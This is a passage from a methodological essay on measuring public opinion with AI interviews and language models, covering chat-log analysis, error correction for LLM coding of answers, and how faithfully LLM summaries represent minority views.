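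A participant who has a model translate or tidy up their own view may give a clearer answer, and a rule against all AI assistance would exclude people who write with difficulty. Assistance becomes a problem when the model supplies the opinion. Guven and colleagues avoided this by having participants come to campus and type in a room next to the interviewer's, which isn't feasible for a study of tens of thousands of people. A large project could compare the typed answers with a spoken subsample, or look for clusters of suspiciously similar answers.

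### Logs of ordinary chats

Researchers can instead study what people type to an AI when no one is interviewing them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each analysed about 250,000 conversations without reading them. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the grouped results.

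Logs are good evidence of behaviour. The Stanford group found that people set the direction while Claude assisted in nearly three quarters of conversations. People can't easily report this kind of behaviour themselves, as the gap between interviews and logs in Anthropic's trial suggested.

Attitudes are much harder to extract. Anthropic's appendix to the report (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who wants every user's attitude to running. Claude would supply one for each conversation and might conclude that a person who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer sitting still. Anthropic advises researchers to allow a "nothing notable" answer. For most questions about society, that answer would fit nearly every chat, so the evidence would come only from the few people who discuss politics with a chatbot. Errors are also hard to catch when nobody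 can read the conversations. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected a badly phrased question had made them misleading.

Even if Claude read every chat perfectly, a request would show what a person wanted for themselves, at that moment, from a tool that already existed. A job applicant who asks for a cover letter may think AI-written applications are ruining recruitment, but use one because all the other applicants do. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this kind of situation in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). American students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for a month if their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave. Their usage logs would have shown that they liked TikTok, but not that they would have preferred everyone to leave it.

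Logs have an advantage over interviews because people have no researcher to impress. An unprompted complaint to a chatbot about surveillance is fair evidence that someone holds that view. But logs can't show what rules people would choose for everyone. Anthropic gives a similar reason for building its interviewer, saying that to learn how people feel about AI and what role they imagine for it, "we need to ask people directly".

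### People without a fixed opinion

So far, measurement error has meant the difference between a recorded answer and what the person really thinks. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that on most issues, most people have no fully formed opinion for a survey to record. They have many considerations, which often conflict. A question brings a few of these to mind, and the person answers by averaging them. Recent news, earlier questions and the question's wording affect which ones come to mind. The theory explains why answers change with question order and wording, and why the same person may give different answers a few weeks apart.

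A short poll and a long interview can disagree even if neither is flawed. Suppose a person has six considerations in favour of letting AI screen job applicants and four against. If one consideration, drawn at random, decides the answer, they say yes 60% of the time. If a conversation brings up five, each drawn independently, and the majority decides, they say yes 68% of the time. If everyone in a country were like this, a one-question poll would find 60% support, while an interview that brought up fifteen considerations would find 79%.

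Other political scientists think the theory makes opinion look less stable than it is. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that people's measured positions are much more stable over time when researchers average their answers to many questions on the same subject. On this account, much of the instability is noise in single questions. The two views are partly compatible, since a person can lean steadily in one direction without having a fixed answer to any particular question. A steady leaning is more likely on taxes or abortion, which people have argued about for decades, than on how a chatbot should handle a request for medical advice.

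The true value depends on the claim. An answer about whether someone used a chatbot last week is either right or wrong. For an attitude, Austin and colleagues conclude that AI interviews leave researchers with "no clear answer about which constitutes a 'true' attitude". One workable definition is the average answer a person would give to a specified question in a specified setting, so the question is part of what is being estimated. Another is the average over many reasonable wordings, models and prompts. Researchers can estimate this average by randomly assigning participants to different versions, and the spread between versions shows how much the result depends on the method. A third is considered opinion, meaning what people would think after learning about an issue and discussing it, which deliberative polls try to measure.

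## What happens to the percentages when a language model sorts the answers?

Researchers have to sort people's answers into categories before they can count them. A language model that does this coding needs a category list, an instruction and the text of an answer. *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a typical instruction. The model was to act as a survey expert, assign a person's reason for taking part in a survey to exactly one of 22 categories, such as "curiosity" or "incentive", and make its best guess in hard cases. The researchers submitted each answer separately so that earlier answers could not affect the label. They also shuffled the categories every time, because a category's position in the list can affect how often a model chooses it. They then compared the model's labels for 5,072 German answers with the labels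 two people had already assigned.

Giving each person one label works for short answers that give one reason. A long interview may contain several concerns, so the model can instead decide yes or no for each category. This also makes the error in each category easier to calculate, because a person wrongly left out of one category is no longer automatically counted in another.

### Sensitivity and specificity

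Sensitivity is the share of people who expressed a view whom the model labels as having expressed it. Specificity is the share of people who did not express the view whom the model correctly leaves unlabelled. Together they determine the published figure:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first term is the correct labels and the second is the false ones. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the results are as follows:

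| True share | Correctly labelled | Falsely labelled | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.75% | 9.25% |
| 20% | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| 40% | 36% | 3% | 39% |
| 60% | 54% | 2% | 56% |

A concern that 5% of people expressed appears as 9.25%, and more than half of the people counted as expressing it never did. The model still coded 94.75% of the transcripts correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for rare views, since a program that never applied the label would code 95% of the transcripts correctly.

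The errors also shrink the differences between concerns. The 40% concern is eight times as common as the 5% one but looks only about four times as common. If specificity differs between concerns, their order can reverse. A concern that 8% of people expressed, coded with a specificity of 99%, is reported as 8.1% and ranks below the 5% concern, which is reported as 9.25%.

Classifying more transcripts does not correct the percentage, because the same classifier makes the same kinds of error throughout. With 80,000 transcripts, an estimate of 9.25% has a standard margin of error of 0.2 points, but the actual error is 4.25 points.

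A classifier this inaccurate can still help to show that a rare view exists. If one person in a thousand expressed a view, that would be 80 of the 80,000. The model would label about 4,070 transcripts as expressing it, including 72 of those 80. The reported share of 5.1% would be about fifty times the true share, but a small team could read the 4,070 transcripts and find the 72 real cases.

### Inverting the formula

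A researcher who knows both rates can solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the rare concern, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%.

Epidemiologists correct the results of screening tests in the same way. For rare views, a small change in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected share. In the 81,000 interviews, Anthropic's classifier labeled 6.7% of participants as raising existential risk. If its sensitivity was 90%, the true share was 2% at a specificity of 95% and 6.4% at a specificity of 99%.

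The researcher also has to estimate specificity from a sample. If they check 200 transcripts that don't contain the view and find a specificity of 95%, the margin of error is about 3 points, which becomes about 3.4 points on the corrected estimate of 5%. Rates taken from another project may be wrong altogether, since a model that codes one-line answers well may do worse on rambling interviews.

### Auditing a random subsample

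It is safer to have people code a random sample of the project's own transcripts and measure the model's error there. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract that error from the model's figure, as researchers do when they correct simulated respondents with real ones. Let *n* be the number of audited transcripts and *N* the number of others:

estimate = model's share in the *N* others − (model's share in the audit − human coders' share in the audit)

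standard error = √(variance of the model's errors / *n* + variance of the model's labels / *N*)

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose a project has 82,000 transcripts and draws 2,000 at random for human coding.

1. The model finds the concern in 9.25% of the other 80,000.
2. In the audit, human coders find it in 100 transcripts, or 5%. The model labelled 90 of those and 95 others, which makes 185, or 9.25%.
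3. The model is therefore 4.25 points too high, and the estimate is 9.25 − 4.25 = 5%.
4. The model's error is +1 in 95 audited transcripts, −1 in 10 and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 105/2,000 − 0.0425² = 0.0507. The variance of the labels is 0.0925 × 0.9075 = 0.0839.
5. The standard error is √(0.0507/2,000 + 0.0839/80,000) = 0.0051, so the interval is 5% plus or minus 1 point.

The 2,000 human labels alone would have given a margin of error of 0.96 points, so in this example the 80,000 machine labels added no precision. The method improves precision only if the model's errors vary less than the answers do, which is hard to achieve for a rare view.

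Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, uses the audit more efficiently. It first learns how much the model's label is worth. In the example, 90 of the 185 labelled transcripts really contained the concern, so each label counts as 0.49 of a case. Among the 1,815 unlabelled ones, 10 contained it, so each counts as 0.006. The researcher then gives every transcript a corrected value:

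corrected value = prediction + (R/π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 for audited transcripts and 0 for the others, and π is the chance that a transcript entered the audit, here 2,000/82,000. The error left in each audited transcript is therefore multiplied by 41 to account for the transcripts nobody checked. The estimate is the average of the corrected values. The researcher splits the transcripts into parts and learns the predictions for each part from the other parts, so that no prediction is tested on the data that produced it.

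| True share | Model's labels alone | 2,000 human labels alone | Prediction-powered inference | Design-based supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.25% ± 0.20 | 5% ± 0.96 | 5% ± 1.01 | 5% ± 0.74 |
| 40% | 39% ± 0.34 | 40% ± 2.15 | 40% ± 1.21 | 40% ± 1.16 |

For the common concern, the model's labels make the audit as precise as 6,000 to 7,000 human-coded transcripts. Both methods remove the bias, however bad the model is, if the researchers chose the audited transcripts at random with known probabilities and the human labels are right.

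Egami and colleagues tested their method on existing collections of about 500 texts, with 100 human labels per collection. In a misinformation task, an open model's labels were 77.6% accurate. Estimates based on those labels alone missed the true share by 9 points, and intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so only 0.6% of the time. After correction, the bias was zero and the intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone, so most of the information came from the human labels. Accuracy did not predict bias well. In a task about emotions, the model's labels were only 70.3% accurate, but their average bias was 2 points because many errors cancelled out.

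Rare categories need a larger or better-targeted audit. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a model put about 10% of responses into the category of interest, so a random sample of 200 would have contained only about 20. The researchers drew 100 responses at random and included extra positives in the second 100. They reported agreement on the random half separately, because choosing cases by the model's label can make the model look better than it is. Design-based supervised learning allows this uneven selection if the researcher knows each transcript's chance of entering the audit.

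### How accurate the coding is

Early results were good on easy material. In *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?*, Mellon, Bailey and colleagues (2024) had six models sort British survey answers about the country's most important issue into 50 categories. Such answers are usually short and concern issues that newspapers discuss every day. The best model, Claude-1.3, reached 93.9% accuracy, which Rothschild and colleagues describe as within a percentage point of human coders. Accuracy drops when the task needs more interpretation. In *An Empirical Investigation into the Utility of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 coded 97% of answers correctly on straightforward questions and 88% to 91% on complex ones.

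In the German test by von der Heyde and colleagues, accuracy depended heavily on the model and the category. They scored each category with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the answers that belong in the category and adds few that don't. GPT-4o averaged about 0.7 across the categories, and two smaller open models, from Meta and Mistral, did much worse. All three scored around 0.9 on "incentive", "interest" and "fun", but at most 0.3 on "no reason" and "other", which were among the most common categories in the human coding. GPT-4o gave nearly identical labels when the researchers ran it twice, so repeating the coding would not have revealed its errors. After further training on 4,048 human-coded answers, GPT-4o averaged 0.87, and its category shares matched the human ones.

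Those models date from 2024. The best recent evidence comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), which uses yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, coded 100 texts per study with identical instructions. The paper measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average agreement with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the human coders agreed with one another at 0.28, and the models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44.

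Recent models thus match people who have read the instructions carefully. That is an achievement, but the standard is fairly low because the three coders had no training on the tasks and never discussed hard cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. A model can also match the average human coder and still produce a biased percentage if its mistakes mostly go in one direction.

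Sorting answers is harder with a long list of categories. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five models and three trained people code messages that teachers had sent to an AI tool, using a list of 72 codes. They measured agreement between two coders by dividing the number of codes both had used by the number either had used. Agreement averaged 0.52 between two humans and 0.30 between a human and a model. An education researcher then compared 855 pairs of codings without knowing who had produced them. In the human–model pairs where the researcher had a preference, they chose the human coding 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

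The even split hides large differences between models and between codes. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons against humans, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same company, won 37%. GPT-4o gave no code to 41% of messages, while human coders left 2% blank. When only one side had applied the code for designing a final assessment, the expert endorsed 75% of the human uses and 21% of the models' uses, so the models had low specificity there. For the code for questions that invite deeper inquiry, the expert endorsed 65% of the models' uses and 23% of the human ones. One expert's judgement is weak evidence about any single code, but these results give a project little reason to assume that its own categories all have the same error rates.

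### When the human coders are wrong, or disagree

An audit treats the human labels as correct, which can cause large errors when a view is rare. For example, a perfect model might be audited against a human coder with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If 5% of transcripts contain the view, the coder will label 9.25% as containing it, and the model will have labelled fewer than half of those. The perfect model's sensitivity would then be measured as 49%, and the correction would raise its accurate estimate of 5% to 9.25%.

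*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds another layer of checking. The model labels everything, ordinary coders label a random audit sample, and an expert labels a random part of that sample. The expert can review a larger share of the cases where the coders disagreed, but must also review some where they agreed, because coders can make the same mistake. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which then correct the model's. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels. Chew and Williams define the true label as the one the expert procedure would assign, which is a modest and sensible definition when the category is a matter of judgement.

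Some answers are ambiguous, so coders can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, "I suppose my job will look different in ten years" may or may not be a worry about employment. Nakamura and colleagues found that, in the more reliable studies, the models agreed with a human coder on about 89% of texts where the other two humans agreed, and on about 66% where those two differed. The models also disagreed most with one another on the texts that divided people. Researchers can therefore use disagreement between models to find unclear cases, then rewrite the coding rules. In one study, clearer rules raised agreement among the humans from about 0.27 to 0.64.

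For texts that remain unclear, they propose publishing a range. If 30% of transcripts clearly contain a worry and another 12% can reasonably be read either way, the share is between 30% and 42%. Collecting more transcripts would not narrow this range, and reporting a single figure would hide an arbitrary decision about the unclear 12%.

### Other prompts, versions and languages

A researcher could usually have chosen another model or worded the instruction differently, and these choices can change the labels. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, asked three Llama models to classify 816 biomedical papers, then changed the order of the options or asked which options did *not* apply. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, and the larger models were more stable. In rare categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' labels were unreliable in these tests.

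Such changes can alter a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 13 million labels from 18 models and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, mostly of the kind "group A says this more than group B". Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The most common error was missing a real difference. By picking the model and prompt wording that gave the result they wanted, the researchers could also produce a false difference in 94% of the cases where none existed. With only 100 human labels and no machine labels, the rate of false differences was around 10%. The corrections also kept false differences rare, but missed many more real ones because their intervals are wider. Newer models would presumably do better, but even highly accurate models in the study were prone to errors when a difference was near the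 threshold of statistical significance. The researchers recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

Changing the model version between surveys can create a false trend. If sensitivity stays at 90% but specificity improves from 95% to 97% between two monthly surveys, a concern held by a steady 5% of respondents appears to fall from 9.25% to 7.35%. Researchers can correct for this by recoding the old transcripts with the new model or by auditing both months.

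Language differences cause the same problem when countries are compared. Rothschild and colleagues warn that transcription and translation errors are worst for languages with little training data and for culturally specific expressions. Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries express a concern, and translation reduces the model's sensitivity from 90% to 70% in one of them. With a 5% false-positive rate in both countries, the reported shares are 39% and 31%, and a reader will mistake the eight-point gap for a cultural difference. An audit of English transcripts would not detect the translation error, so each major language needs its own random sample and coders who can read the original.

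Models may also classify too many answers as neutral. Rothschild and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rogers and Zhang of Chinese social media posts about the war in Ukraine, in which the models classified more posts as neutral than human coders did. One possible cause is the training that makes public chatbots harmless and polite. If a model moves one in five positive and one in five negative answers to neutral, a group that is 40% positive, 20% neutral and 40% negative becomes 32%, 36% and 32%, and so looks less divided than it is.

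Using several models helps check whether the results depend on the choice of model, but the models can agree and still be wrong. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) describes a study in which models from three companies coded each answer and a fourth settled the differences. Its researchers state that high agreement between the models establishes reliability, not validity. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 32% of the codes that human coders had applied were not assigned by any model, so a vote among the models could not have recovered them.

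### The category list

All these rates apply only when a suitable category exists. Haaland et al. (2026), in *Open-Ended Survey Data*, point out that open questions don't require researchers to know the possible answers in advance. A fixed category list partly restores that requirement after the interview. If the list has no entry for worries about children's friendships with chatbots, those answers end up under "wellbeing", "dependency" or "other", and the results can't include a figure for them.

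A model can write the list of categories itself after reading the answers, but another reader may produce a different one. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and human coders independently build categories for 903 answers from European PhD students. They scored how well the two versions agreed on which pairs of answers belonged together, from 0 (random) to 1 (identical). Agreement averaged 0.61 for the detailed codes and 0.54 for the broader themes, but was only 0.31 for themes about students' finances. Just one person coded each question, so some of the gap may reflect that person's habits. The human coders still said they would support using the model's coding.

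Automatic grouping has similar problems. Anthropic warns that its tool for analysing Claude conversations produces different clusters when run twice on the same data, and can split one topic across several clusters. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. The tool also merges or drops very small clusters for a good reason, to protect privacy, but this means people with rare views lose their category.

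Rare views can disappear even earlier, when a model drafts the list of categories from a sample of the transcripts. If one participant in a thousand holds a view, a sample of 500 transcripts has only a 39% chance of including anyone who holds it, and the model seldom creates a category for a single mention. It then codes the other transcripts using a list that has no category for the view. To find and count it, someone has to read a random sample of the answers filed under "other", add the missing categories and code all the transcripts again.

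## Does the written summary say what people said?

Even if a model sorts every answer correctly, its written summary can mislead. Most readers see only a few paragraphs, not a table of codes, and the model may have written those paragraphs straight from the transcripts without counting anything.

### Summaries of summaries

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Participants in the German chat interviews on migration typed about 300 words each. At that length, 80,000 people would produce 24 million words. The usual solution is to split the transcripts into batches, have the model summarise each batch, and then summarise the summaries. *Nomad* (2026), which describes an automated research system, explains that its designers work in stages because a single request either loses detail or exceeds the model's limit.

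Rare views can get lost between the stages. Suppose a project randomly divides 10,000 interviews into 100 batches of 100, and each batch summary includes only views expressed by at least five people in the batch. Real models don't follow such an exact rule, but a short summary has to leave something out.

| Share who expressed the view | Average number per batch | Batch summaries that mention it |
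|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 18 of 100 |
| 5% | 5 | 56 of 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 98 of 100 |
| 60% | 60 | 100 of 100 |

If 10,000 people's answers are summarized in batches of 100, and each batch summary keeps only views that at least 5% of the batch expressed, a view that 3% of people expressed will reach the cut-off by chance in about 18 of the 100 batches. If the final summary keeps only views that appear in at least a quarter of the batch summaries, it will usually omit this one, although 300 people expressed it. Larger batches make this worse if the cut-off stays at 5%. In a batch of 1,000, about 30 people would express the view, but it would need 50.

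The final stage also can't distinguish a view that 10% of people hold from one that 60% hold, because both appear in nearly every batch summary. A model that estimates how common a view is from how often it appears in those summaries would describe both as widespread.

### How prose goes wrong

Suppose 100 parents discuss AI tutors in schools. 55 are in favour and 45 are against, and three of the opponents say that the tutors don't work for deaf children. A summary could misrepresent them in several ways:

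| Error | What appears in the summary |
|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about deaf children |
| Distortion | "Some parents want AI tutors for deaf children" |
| False agreement | "Parents welcome AI tutors, with safeguards" |
| Vague quantity | "Many parents are in favour, though some have doubts" |
| Dependence on order | Cost as the main objection if those transcripts come first, cheating if they come last |
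| Prior beliefs | "Parents worry about privacy", which nobody mentioned |

A reader can find a distortion by comparing a sentence in the summary with the transcripts behind it. An omitted view has no sentence to compare, so the reader has to start from the transcripts and look for each view in the summary.

A summary can overstate agreement even when the model has read everything. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, attribute this to how models combine conflicting opinions rather than to missing information. Vague quantity words can also make disagreement seem smaller than it is. "Some parents have doubts" is true if 45 out of 100 do, but most readers will picture far fewer.

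A model's prior beliefs are harder to detect, because its guess about the public may sound more plausible than what these particular people said. Tests that give models no transcripts show how inaccurate such guesses can be. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models simulated the members of a real panel that had discussed whether to resume building a plant. Initially, 57% of the real members favoured resuming, but the models' figures ranged from 29% to 89%.

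Models also misrepresent the kinds of arguments people make. *DOCKET* (2026) compared real public comments on US regulations with comments that models wrote on behalf of various groups. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the human ones, and the models' comments contained almost no personal experience.

None of these experiments shows that such beliefs get into a model's summary of real transcripts. Researchers could test this by swapping the numbers of supporters and opponents in the transcripts. The summary should change to match, and any part that stays the same probably came from the model's expectations.

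### The deliberation study

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, asked people whether summaries represented their opinions. Five of the ten questions had two sides, such as whether to accept more refugees, and the other five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of sets of these opinions.

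Six new people judged each summary, for a total of 4,500 judges. Each judge first wrote an opinion on the question. They then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The judges were not the people whose opinions the model had summarised. If a summary of a small set of opinions didn't mention a judge's view, perhaps nobody in that set held it. A low rating could therefore reflect sampling error as well as bad writing.

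To compare 18 models, the researchers trained a small language model on 3,600 of the judgements and used it to score every summary against each opinion in the input. On the remaining judgements, its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they prompted without examples. On two new topics, its correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The scores are therefore rough, and comparisons between groups of people are reliable only if the scoring model makes similar errors for each group.

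The summarising models' overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to ratings of about 3.4 and 4.0 out of 5, so even the weakest model did passably. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models failed to use the larger sets. Another possible reason is that the later opinions mostly repeated the earlier ones.

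To study minority views more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. Across the ten original questions, minority opinions scored about 0.036 lower.

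A gap of 0.08 is about two thirds of a point on the judges' five-point scale. That is slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, so belonging to a minority mattered about as much as the choice of model.

Some gap is reasonable, because a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will treat rare views more briefly. But the average doesn't show whether the models shortened minority opinions or dropped them. If an omitted opinion scores 0.4 lower than an included one, a gap of 0.08 could mean that a fifth of the minority opinions were missing. The participants may also have been wrong about whether they were in the minority.

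The evidence that input order affects the summaries is weaker than the study's introduction suggests. In an appendix to the revised version, Zhu and colleagues report testing two models and finding no consistent effect. The introduction, however, describes the summaries as sensitive to order, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study for that claim.

### The European Parliament study

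Order had a much clearer effect on summaries of parliamentary debates. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates (1,242 speeches) from 2005 and 2006.

The researchers first needed a suitable measure, because standard scores compare a summary as a whole with its source, which can hide serious errors. In their example, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. On a common similarity measure, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions scored 0.72 and one that left out Ringo scored 0.71, while an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.62.

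Cunningham and colleagues therefore had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compared the reconstruction with the original speech. The summary has omitted a speaker if the model finds nothing about them, and has distorted their speech if the model finds claims they never made. With this method, the accurate paraphrase scored higher than the other two summaries. When three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers, 96% of their judgements were favourable.

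The summaries underrepresented speakers in the middle of a debate. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, often left them out entirely. The Claude models favoured early speakers, and GPT-5 covered speakers most evenly. An instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on this bias.

A change of procedure worked better. In the most structured version, the model first filled in a form for every speech, with headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then summarised all the issues together, all the positions together, and so on, before combining these into a final summary. The study's regression results imply the following scores, where 1 would be a perfect match:

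| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, structured | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, structured | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, structured | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The structured method represented speakers more equally, partly by lowering the scores of those the model had favoured. With Claude Sonnet 4, the middle speaker's score rose by 0.09 and the first speaker's fell by 0.08. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since GPT-5 in one step represented the middle speaker better than Claude Sonnet 4 did with the structured method.

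Both this method and batching work in stages, but the form gives every speaker a separate record, while a batch summary can leave a person out at the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which summarising in stages improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened those of other kinds of text. They attribute their better result to stages that follow the structure of a debate.

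The summaries also still represented speakers of languages with less training data less faithfully, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations often passed through a third language, so some of the loss may have happened in translation. Several models also represented left-of-centre parties more faithfully, mainly by including more of what their members had said. The comparison accounts for when people spoke but not for how long or specific their speeches were, so it doesn't establish that the models favoured the left's opinions.

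The two studies' results on order are compatible. Zhu and colleagues used short opinions and didn't ask the models to attribute them to anyone, while summarizing a debate requires keeping track of who said what in much longer texts. Interview transcripts are closer to speeches in length, but their order is usually arbitrary, so researchers can shuffle them and summarize them several times. Views that appear in only some versions depend on order.

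### Newer models

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well omit less. Later tests have focused more on how models organise opinions than on the prose they write. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops that accept food stamps must stock. The models were right 91% to 96% of the time about whether a comment supported or opposed the rule.

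The models disagreed much more about the reasons. When each model named a comment's main argument in its own words, all four chose the same theme for only 1.4% of comments, even after the researchers grouped similar labels. Some of the disagreement was harmless, since a comment could make more than one argument. One shop worker's comment received labels including "small store burden" and "inventory waste", and the worker had complained about both. When the models chose from a fixed list of 17 categories, all four agreed on 30% of comments, and their accuracy against human labels ranged from 41% to 70%.

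Two models could therefore give a ministry the same count of supporters but different accounts of why people objected. Najera and colleagues recommend keeping each model's reading and having a person review the comments on which the models disagree. A model that writes a summary directly makes the same choices but leaves no labels to compare. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes checking such a summary by extracting the proposals and arguments from both it and the debate, then comparing the two structures.

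### Counting before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues separate deciding what a group thinks from writing the summary. In their test on film reviews, a model first recorded each critic's opinion of seven aspects, such as plot and pacing, as positive or negative. A formula then chose the overall description that disagreed least with the critics taken together, and a language model only put this description into words.

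They compared this with giving a model all the reviews and asking it to combine them. GPT-4.1 scored the results from 1 to 10. With a small Llama model, the score for covering the critics' opinions rose from 1.5 to 6.9. The score for conveying how common each opinion was, which comes closest to a test of quantity words, rose from 1.3 to 6.6. GPT-5 didn't benefit. Its scores fell from 6.7 to 5.1 for showing disagreement and from 6.8 to 6.2 for conveying how common each opinion was.

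The formula may be unsuitable for public opinion. If 60 critics like a film's plot and 40 don't, a summary that calls the plot good disagrees with fewer critics than one that calls it bad. If the formula simply adds up the disagreements, the summary will call the plot good and omit the view of the other 40 critics. Aghaebe and colleagues wanted to avoid majority voting, but on a single yes-or-no question with no other constraints, adding up disagreements gives the same result as a majority vote.

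A summary of public opinion would be better if it kept the counts. In the batch example, each batch summary would include a line such as "doesn't work for deaf children: 3 of 100", and these would add up to about 300 of 10,000. The final summary could then put a number beside each claim instead of "some" or "many". The counts would still contain the coding model's misclassifications, but researchers can measure those with an audit.

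### Choosing participants' own statements

Another option is to print participants' own statements. This removes the risk of a bad paraphrase, but somebody has to choose which ones to print. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared rules for choosing them, using American discussions of protest in which participants also voted on one another's statements.

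One of the rules, justified representation, comes from the theory of elections. Suppose *n* people take part and the summary has room for *k* statements. If a group of at least *n*/*k* people all approve of the same statement, at least one member of that group must approve of a statement in the summary. With 300 people and five statements, the guarantee applies to groups of at least 60 people, or 20% of participants. A group making up 3% of participants gets a guarantee only if the summary has at least 34 statements.

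The guarantee is also weak for the groups it covers, because it requires only one of the 60 to approve of a chosen statement. A stricter version assigns participants to the chosen statements as evenly as possible, so that a few popular statements can't satisfy the rule alone.

No rule was best on every measure. On the more controversial questions, when the summary had room for only two or three statements, rules based on justified representation left the fewest people without a statement they approved of. Choosing the most popular statements did no better than choosing at random, because popular statements tended to repeat one another. Hafid and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 mini to choose, but it did worse than most of the rules and sometimes returned fewer statements than requested.

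Applying these rules requires knowing which statements each person approves of. Participants in the protest discussions voted on only a few statements, and a model predicted the rest of their votes. People interviewed alone by a chatbot cast no votes, so a project like the 81,000 interviews would have to predict every approval or invite people back to vote. Even a well-chosen set of statements doesn't give the reader percentages, so it works best alongside a table of counts.

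### Linking sentences to their sources

A summary can also link each sentence to the passages that support it. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system that extracts evidence from the 4,325 responses to an EU consultation on digital fairness and displays it on an interactive dashboard. Such links let a reader quickly spot an invented quotation or a reversed position.

Links to quotations are less helpful for checking claims about quantities. To check a claim about "most people", readers need links to the full count and to the rule for deciding who was included.

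Links don't reveal omissions either. To find them, a researcher can draw 200 transcripts at random, write down the main points of each, and check whether the summary includes them. If 3% of participants hold a view, about six of the 200 will express it, and the chance of finding none is about 0.2%. Reading 200 transcripts takes a small team a few days, which is little work compared with conducting 80,000 interviews.

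### Asking people whether the summary represents them

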